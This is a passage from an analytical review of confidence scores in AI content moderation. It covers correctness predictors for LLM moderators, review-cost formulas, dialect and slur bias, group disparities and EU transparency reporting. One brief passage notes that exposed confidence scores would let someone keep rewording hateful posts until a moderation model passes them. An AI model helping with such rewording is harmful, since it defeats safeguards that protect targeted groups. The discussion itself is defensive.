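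The moderation model answers with one digit: 0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 2 if the evidence is inconclusive and 3 if the definition is. In the same reply, it states its confidence. The API also returns logprobs for the 20 most likely tokens. From these, Bachar and colleagues compute the following features:

| Features | How they obtain them |
|---|---|
| Highest probability, gap and ratio between the top two, entropy | From the five most likely tokens, rescaled to sum to one |
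| Gap and ratio between the top two, entropy | From the four permitted digits only, rescaled in the same way |
| Difference between the top two logprobs | From each of these two sets |
| Stated confidence from 0 to 100, and a band from "very low" to "very high" | The model writes both |
| Two flags, for inconclusive evidence and inconclusive definition | Whether the model answered 2 or 3 |

All of these signals come from the models' outputs alone. Bachar and colleagues also computed features from the models' written reasoning but left them out of their results, because asking for reasoning made the models more confident and worsened their calibration.

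If the model answers 2 or 3, they ask again and allow only "yes" or "no", so they can mark the answer right or wrong. They then fit a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, and convert its output into a probability.

They used two datasets. One has 1,680 English texts that OpenAI published, labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Each pairing of a text with a category counts as a separate decision. The other is Levi and colleagues' set of 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, in twelve languages. The model receives the title and description, the thumbnail, a transcript, and the video or frames from it. It decides whether the video features drugs, alcohol or tobacco; death, injury or military conflict; or content for children. In Levi and colleagues' tests, all six models classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction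 as drug content, an error that comparing one model with another would not reveal.

The baselines were the highest probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, and the entropy. Their AUROCs for predicting correctness were almost the same, so the table gives only the one for the highest probability.

| Model | Texts: highest probability | Texts: trained predictor | Videos: highest probability | Videos: trained predictor |
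|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.839 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4o | 0.903 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.817 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.856 | 0.898 | 0.673 | 0.694 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.828 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.899 | 0.921 | 0.740 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | – | 0.747 | 0.747 |
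| Llama 3.2 11B | – | – | 0.708 | 0.707 |

On the texts, the trained predictor has a higher AUROC for all seven models, by 0.038 on average. On the videos, the average gain is only 0.003, and the AUROC for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is 0.069 lower. Each video test contained just 45 errors, so chance alone typically moves these AUROCs by about 0.04. Bachar and colleagues describe their predictor as consistently better than the baselines, but its AUROCs are consistently higher only on the texts.

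The predictor also learned from hundreds or thousands of marked answers, while the baselines rank answers without any training. A regression trained on the highest probability and the answer itself would be a fairer comparison. The features don't include whether the model answered "yes" or "no", although one of the two answers is often much less reliable than the other.

Bachar and colleagues removed one group of features at a time. For most models, removing the token probabilities raised the cost more than removing any other group. Removing stated confidence raised it by roughly 5% to 15%. They didn't test hidden states, which the GPT and Gemini APIs don't provide, but they could have for Qwen and Llama.

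### Unclear content or an unclear rule

Answers 2 and 3 are meant to distinguish two reasons for doubt. Suppose a policy covers videos featuring alcohol. If a video shows a glass of brown liquid and has no caption or transcript, the evidence is inconclusive, because the liquid could be whisky or tea. If the video clearly shows alcohol-free beer, the definition is inconclusive, because the policy doesn't settle whether alcohol-free beer counts.

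Bachar and colleagues propose sending the first kind of case to senior reviewers and responding to the second with a clearer policy or retraining. This division is sensible because a reviewer can judge the alcohol-free beer case by case, but the next reviewer may decide differently until someone amends the rule. Split votes among annotators are another reason to escalate a case, but reviewers can't tell from the votes which of these problems caused the split.

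There is little evidence that models can tell the two apart. They gave these answers in fewer than 5% of cases. Removing the two flags clearly raised the cost for both Gemini Flash-Lite models, so the flags contain some information about errors. But Bachar and colleagues don't report whether human reviewers would give the same reason for doubt. An operator could check this by asking policy staff to classify a few hundred flagged cases without seeing the model's answer.

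### What the routing saved

Bachar and colleagues based the cost of an uncaught error on customers who leave, and estimated that a review costs about 64% as much. For GPT-4o mini on the texts, they report that their predictor cut the cost by 71%, from $132 with the best baseline to $38. Trusting every answer cost $127.

These figures understate what an operator would spend. The formula is

$$C = c_{\text{err}} \cdot \text{missed} + (c_{\text{rev}} - c_{\text{err}}) \cdot \text{caught} + c_{\text{rev}} \cdot \text{needless}$$

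where "missed" counts the errors the system trusted, "caught" the errors it sent to review, and "needless" the correct answers it sent to review. A caught error already saves money by not appearing in the first term. Subtracting $c_{\text{err}}$ in the second term counts that saving again.

The published numbers allow an approximate correction. The test set had 135 errors, and trusting them all cost $127, or about $0.94 per error. The predictor sent 148 answers to review at about $0.60 each, for a total of $89. For the formula to give $38, about 95 of those answers must have been wrong, leaving 40 missed errors that cost $38. The real total is therefore about $127, the same as with no reviews. About 64% of the reviewed answers were wrong, which is the break-even point because a review costs about 64% as much as an error.

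Applying the same correction to the other results gives no clear saving over trusting the model in any of the sixteen combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4o mini, the predictor was still much better than the baselines at choosing which decisions to send for review, and the best baseline's corrected total is about $229.

The double counting also makes reviews look more worthwhile than they are. With calibrated scores and these costs, the model should decide alone when its score is above 0.36, but the formula gives 0.68 as the best threshold. Bachar and colleagues chose thresholds by testing them on separate data and found that the best were near 0.5.

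Reviews are worthwhile when errors are expensive compared with reviewers' time. If an uncaught error cost $5, the same 148 reviews would cut the total cost from $675 to about $289.

### When nobody may read the text

Some AI services promise customers that no employee will read their prompts, so doubtful decisions can't go to a person. Microsoft's CorrectGuard is designed for this situation. Its predictor needs only the text and the guard's verdict to estimate whether the verdict is correct, so it can score private traffic automatically. In a stricter version of this situation, even the predictor isn't allowed to see the text.

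Faulkner and colleagues used three open guards as stand-ins for closed ones. On datasets of harmful requests, attempts to bypass safety measures and ordinary prompts, Granite Guardian was right 58% of the time, Qwen3Guard 68% and GPT-OSS-Safeguard 69%. GPT-5.4 beat a rule that trusts every verdict by up to 26 percentage points for Granite Guardian, the weakest guard, but only 11 for Qwen3Guard and 14 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

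An operator could accept the verdicts with the highest scores and send the rest to a stronger automated system. If at most 15% of the accepted verdicts may be wrong, the best predictor for each guard lets the operator accept between 37.5% and 52% of all verdicts, depending on the guard. At a limit of 10%, this falls to between 24% and 36%. These shares may be too high, because Faulkner and colleagues pooled all the datasets to compute them, and a predictor can do well on such a mixture partly by identifying which kinds of prompt a guard handles badly.

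For the stricter version, they turned each text into a vector of 3,072 numbers, kept only each number's sign, and added random noise. A small network trained on the result was hardly more accurate than trusting every verdict, with changes of +0.9, −0.5 and +3.1 percentage points for the three guards. At the 10% limit, it could accept 14% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's verdicts and less than 2% of the other two guards'.

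The same kind of network had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.71 with the full vectors, compared with 0.73 to 0.78 for the fine-tuned Phi-4. The vectors come from an OpenAI embedding model with no access to the guard. This fits the finding in *Masked by Consensus* that another model's representation of a question can predict errors about as well as the model's own.

Faulkner and colleagues ran no methods that read hidden states, and mention them only as related work, so their results don't establish how much an operator loses by judging a guard from its outputs alone. That comparison would be fairly easy to run because all three guards are open models. Researchers could train a probe on each guard's hidden states and a small classifier on its verdict probabilities, using the same marked verdicts and holding out the same datasets for both.

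## Who bears the errors in toxicity classification

A review rule that minimizes total loss treats every error alike, regardless of who wrote the comment. But toxicity classifiers make more mistakes on some people's writing than on others', and they make many of those mistakes with high confidence, so a confidence threshold doesn't flag them for review.

### Harmless posts that look toxic

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the early evidence. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. In 2021, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes found that a widely used toxicity service rated the accounts of many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

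Sap and colleagues traced the dialect problem to training labels that already associated African American English with toxicity. The same labels can corrupt a correctness predictor. If annotators marked a harmless tweet as offensive because of its dialect, a model that flags the tweet is scored as correct, and a probe trained on those scores learns to predict that such mistakes are correct.

Newer models still classify text differently depending on its dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 messages in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, with the same content. Of 19 language models, including GPT-5, 18 called the African American Vernacular English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. Törnberg created the dialect versions by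 applying a list of grammatical features, so they may not match how people really write.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted community use among themselves with pride or affection, cause similar errors. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. Members of the targeted communities labelled about 59% of the posts as reclaimed uses, and WildGuard flagged all of these as harmful. Calling every post reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better than that, when the prompt defined reclaimed use. The systems did worst on the slur against Black people, where nearly all of them agreed with the annotators less often than expected by chance.

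The test was somewhat unfair to WildGuard, a model built to judge requests to chatbots. Also, nearly half of the posts come from DynaHate, a dataset by Vidgen and colleagues in which annotators wrote posts to fool a classifier.

Community members disagree about these posts too. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis et al., 2026), 21 people labelled them, and agreement within each community was only 0.06 to 0.21, where 0 is the level expected by chance. The right reading often depends on who wrote the post, which the text may not reveal. If it doesn't, a probe can't find the answer in hidden states that the model computed from the text alone.

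Queer slang causes false alarms even without slurs. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two toxicity classifiers on harmless examples of this slang, and they flagged 7.8% and 31.2% of them. The same communities also get less protection from real abuse. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five missed coded hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and flagged reclaimed slurs and speech opposing hate too often.

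### One threshold, two groups

In this invented example, a model classifies 9,000 comments in standard English and 1,000 in a dialect it handles badly. The operator lets the model decide alone when its confidence is at least 0.9.

| | All comments | Errors | Error rate | Decided by the model | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 9,000 | 450 | 5% | 7,200 | 72 | 1% |
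| Dialect | 1,000 | 160 | 16% | 600 | 120 | 20% |
| Total | 10,000 | 610 | 6.1% | 7,800 | 192 | 2.5% |

The threshold cuts the overall error rate of automatic decisions by more than half, but raises the rate for dialect comments from 16% to 20%. Dialect comments are a tenth of the total, and their share of the automatic errors rises from 26% to 63% because the model had high confidence in most of its mistakes on them.

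If the operator scores each answer only as above or below the threshold, the AUROC for predicting correctness is 0.75 overall. Reporting only that figure would hide the difference between standard English, at 0.84, and the dialect, at 0.41, where higher-confidence answers are less likely to be right.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real data when they tested five datasets of images and text. Average accuracy always rose as the models declined more cases, but on a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-off group fell. On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, declining half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On Civil Comments, the worst group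 gained little, and at some thresholds it lost accuracy.

Their remedy was group DRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever group the model currently performs worst on. Declining to classify uncertain cases helped every group in models trained this way. But the remedy failed when Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tried it with a small language model on Civil Comments. The model's confidence no longer indicated which answers were right, so declining the least confident cases didn't help.

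Surana's ordinary model behaved more like the invented example. When it classified only the 70% of comments it was most confident about, its overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. The error rate for comments mentioning women had been 3.6 percentage points higher than for comments mentioning no group, and this gap almost disappeared. For comments mentioning white people, the gap fell only from 19.9 points to 11.4. The comments it confidently misclassified included anti-racist remarks and plain descriptions, such as "His skin is white like the Clintons." The groups are defined by what a comment mentions, so these errors could affect anyone who writes about race.

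Surana also reports that the model was well calibrated overall, with an expected calibration error of 0.013, but that the error for individual groups ranged from 0.039 to 0.144. Part of that difference may come from sample size, because the measure tends to be too high when few comments are spread over many bins. Surana used 15 bins, and the reported error rises almost steadily as the groups shrink from 566 comments to 83.

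An operator could instead set a separate threshold for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method for keeping every group's error rate within a limit, but warns that groups with high error rates will get fewer automatic decisions. In the invented example, the error rate on dialect comments is at least 16%, whether the operator accepts all the classifications or only the confident ones. With a limit of 5%, all 1,000 dialect comments would therefore go to reviewers, and the people who wrote them would wait longer for a decision. The operator would also have to know, or guess, who writes in the dialect.

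Such delays can have legal consequences. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyse UK law and conclude that a formally neutral uncertainty threshold can have discriminatory effects if it sends one group's cases to slower manual review more often. Their examples are consumer credit and the risk of reoffending, not moderation. They think it is legally safer to show the human decision-maker the uncertain prediction with a warning than to withhold it, but they leave open whether this leads to better decisions. People often accept a model's recommendation even when it is wrong.

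### When accuracy and uncertainty disagree about bias

In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for bias in how a model's uncertainty varies with who labelled the text. They tested eight classifiers trained to detect hate speech and three general language models on two datasets that record annotators' gender and ethnicity. SBIC has about 45,000 messages with three labels each, and CREHate has 1,580 messages with 27 labels each. They divided the annotators into white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women.

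Urbinati and colleagues describe their method as conformal prediction, but they use only its scoring step. Conformal prediction normally scores how badly each label fits the model's output on a set of labeled examples, then uses those scores to choose a cutoff. For a new text, it returns every label that passes the cutoff, and this set contains the right label with a chosen frequency. Urbinati and colleagues don't describe a labeled calibration set or sets of predicted labels, so their results don't carry this guarantee.

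The score, $b(t, y)$, is the mismatch used in *The Ghost Annotator*, a Brier score for label $y$ on text $t$. For each annotator $a$, they compare the annotator's own label $y_a$ with the majority label $y_A$:

$$\delta_a(t) = b(t, y_a) - b(t, y_A)$$

Suppose a model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.60 and most annotators also chose "hateful". Then $\delta$ is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 for an annotator who chose "not hateful" and zero for everyone in the majority.

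The researchers then count how many of a group's values are negative, zero and positive. If $P$ gives these three shares for all annotators and $Q$ gives them for one group, the group's "uncertainty divergence" is

$$D = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The measure is zero when the group does not differ from everyone else, and Urbinati and colleagues treat a high value as a sign of bias. The table compares this measure with F1 for three models on SBIC. The F1 columns show how far each group's score is above or below the model's overall score.

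| Model | Overall F1 | F1, white men | F1, non-white men | Divergence, white men | Divergence, non-white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B | 0.48 | −0.007 | +0.051 | 0.0005 | 0.010 |
| Refugees | 0.57 | −0.007 | +0.029 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |
| IMSyPP | 0.41 | +0.058 | −0.040 | 0.0006 | 0.010 |

For IMSyPP, F1 and divergence both suggest a bias against non-white men. For Olmo and Refugees, the two measures conflict. These models predict non-white men's labels better than any other group's, but divergence is also highest for that group, which an audit based on F1 alone would have missed. Urbinati and colleagues conclude that a model can predict a minority's labels accurately but with low confidence, and may fail that minority when the language changes.

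The divergence can't establish low confidence, however. Substituting the definition of the Brier score gives

$$\delta_a(t) = \frac{2}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\,\bigl[p(y_A) - p(y_a)\bigr]$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of labels. The sign of $\delta$ depends only on which of the two labels the model prefers. A model that gives the majority label 51% and one that gives it 99% produce the same sign, and the divergence uses only signs. It therefore measures how often a group's members depart from the majority and whose side the model then takes.

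A small difference in those departures is enough to explain the results. On SBIC, 4.9% of labels differ from the majority. If the figure were 8% or 9% for non-white men and nothing else differed, their divergence would be about 0.010. The pattern also reverses on CREHate, where non-white men have the lowest divergence for ten of the eleven models. The values for the eleventh model are probably a copying error, since all four group values are identical to another model's values on SBIC.

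A second analysis in the same paper does use the size of $\delta$. The researchers made a 40-bin histogram of each annotator's values, grouped annotators with similar histograms into four clusters, and checked whether the clusters differed in gender and ethnicity. MuRIL, one of the hate speech classifiers, had the lowest uncertainty, but its clusters differed most. Mistral-7B had the best balance between performance and even treatment. This analysis is better evidence that models' uncertainty can differ between groups, although the histograms also reflect how often each annotator departs from the majority.

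A more direct test would check calibration against each group's own labels. For messages that a model classifies as hateful with 80% confidence, it would measure whether 80% of non-white women agree and whether 80% of white men do. CREHate has enough labels per message for this test.

### Fewer people exposed, and faster removal

Automation also prevents harm to reviewers by reducing the number of hateful comments they read. Suppose 3% of 100,000 comments are hateful. Reviewers who read everything will see 3,000 hateful comments. If they read only the 5,000 comments the model is least sure about, and 40% of those are hateful, they will see 2,000. Their total exposure falls by a third, but the hateful share of what they read rises from 3% to 40%. An operator should therefore limit both the size of the review queue and how much of it one person reads in a shift.

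Hateful posts do less damage if they disappear quickly. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) examined 439 million moderation decisions in the EU and found that automated ones tended to be faster, which may be partly because platforms automate the easiest cases. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review. People would otherwise have had to look at that material first.

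### Stored hidden states and known weaknesses

A probe needs hidden states, and hidden states can reveal what users wrote. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) trained moderation probes on the hidden states from every token and layer of a model. To save memory during training, they sometimes computed these states in advance and stored them.

Their data include layer 0, where the model replaces each token with a vector from a fixed table. Anyone with the same open model can look up each vector in that table and recover the exact text. Deeper layers mix information from several tokens, so this lookup no longer works, but probes can still extract properties such as toxicity. An operator should protect stored hidden states as carefully as the comments themselves and delete both at the same time. In live use, the probe runs while the model processes the text,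 so the operator can keep only the score and discard the hidden states.

The scores can also help people evade moderation. Someone who can request a score for any text could keep rewording a hateful post until the model classifies it as acceptable with high confidence. Average error rates by type of content are much safer to publish, because they don't predict the result for a particular post. For example, Hartmann and colleagues found that moderation services miss coded hate. Providers can learn what to fix from that finding, but it doesn't include a wording that will get through.

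### Contesting a decision that nobody reviewed

If the operator keeps scores secret, authors can't see why a reviewer never looked at their posts. The EU's Digital Services Act gives them some protection. Article 17 requires a platform that restricts a post to explain why and to disclose any use of automated means. Article 20 lets users complain to the platform, which can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. Article 21 lets them take the dispute to an independent body.

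Article 17 doesn't mention confidence scores, and most authors would have little use for one. A probe's output is a weighted sum of thousands of numbers, so an author can't rebut it as they could a claim that their post broke a rule. Knowing that no person had read the post, and getting a human review regardless of the score, would help them more. The platform should still record the score and the threshold, so that an auditor can check whether one group's successful appeals come mostly from confident decisions.

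Appeals often succeed. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies that hear disputes, published its results in *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026). Where it could review the content, it disagreed with 70% of platforms' decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech (1,006 of 1,433) and with 45% of hate speech removals (35 of 77).

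These aren't error rates for moderation as a whole, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. Independent review took 65 days on average, and its decisions didn't bind the platform. In 72% of cases, the platform never supplied the content, and the Centre decided for the user by default.

Appeals can't reliably reveal group disparities either. Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that some groups are more likely to appeal than others. If dialect speakers rarely appeal, a classifier that wrongly removes many of their posts can have a low reversal rate.

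### What platforms must report about errors

Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" for automated moderation (reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warned that "accuracy" was too vague. The law doesn't specify what accuracy should be measured against, and when violations are rare, a system that flags nothing is almost always right. Davy calls the figures published under this rule "essentially meaningless".

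Reporting has since become more detailed. The first reports on a common template were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The template covers precision, the share of flagged items that broke the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the system caught. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures from eight platforms.

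These figures allow a simple consistency check. If accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $R$ all describe the same items, the share of those items that broke the rules must be

$$\pi = \frac{1 - A}{(1 - R) + R\,(1 - P)/P}$$

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | below 1% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
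| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 7% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 145% |

Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same items, because together they imply that more than 100% of the items broke the rules. YouTube's recall means its system caught 15 of every 10,000 violations. Its accuracy was 98.9%, the same as if it had never flagged anything. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, although its system missed nearly half of all violations.

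TikTok's figures only make sense if almost every item counted was a violation. Its recall also equals the share of violating content that its systems handled without prior human review, 93.8%. Recall here therefore probably measures how much of the known violating content TikTok handled automatically, and leaves out undetected violations. For the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2%. A fall to 91.8% would mean about ten times the error rate, so TikTok more likely changed what it measures.

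The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered seven and Pinterest none. Even a complete breakdown would hide most of the disparities described above, because it would combine all dialects of a language. It would also leave out languages such as Romani, although Appeals Centre Europe reports many disputes about hatred of Roma people. To reveal those disparities, a platform would have to draw a random sample of posts, have people from the affected communities label them, and publish precision and recall separately for each dialect and each group that the posts mention. It should report both measures for automatic decisions alone, because no reviewer will correct those.
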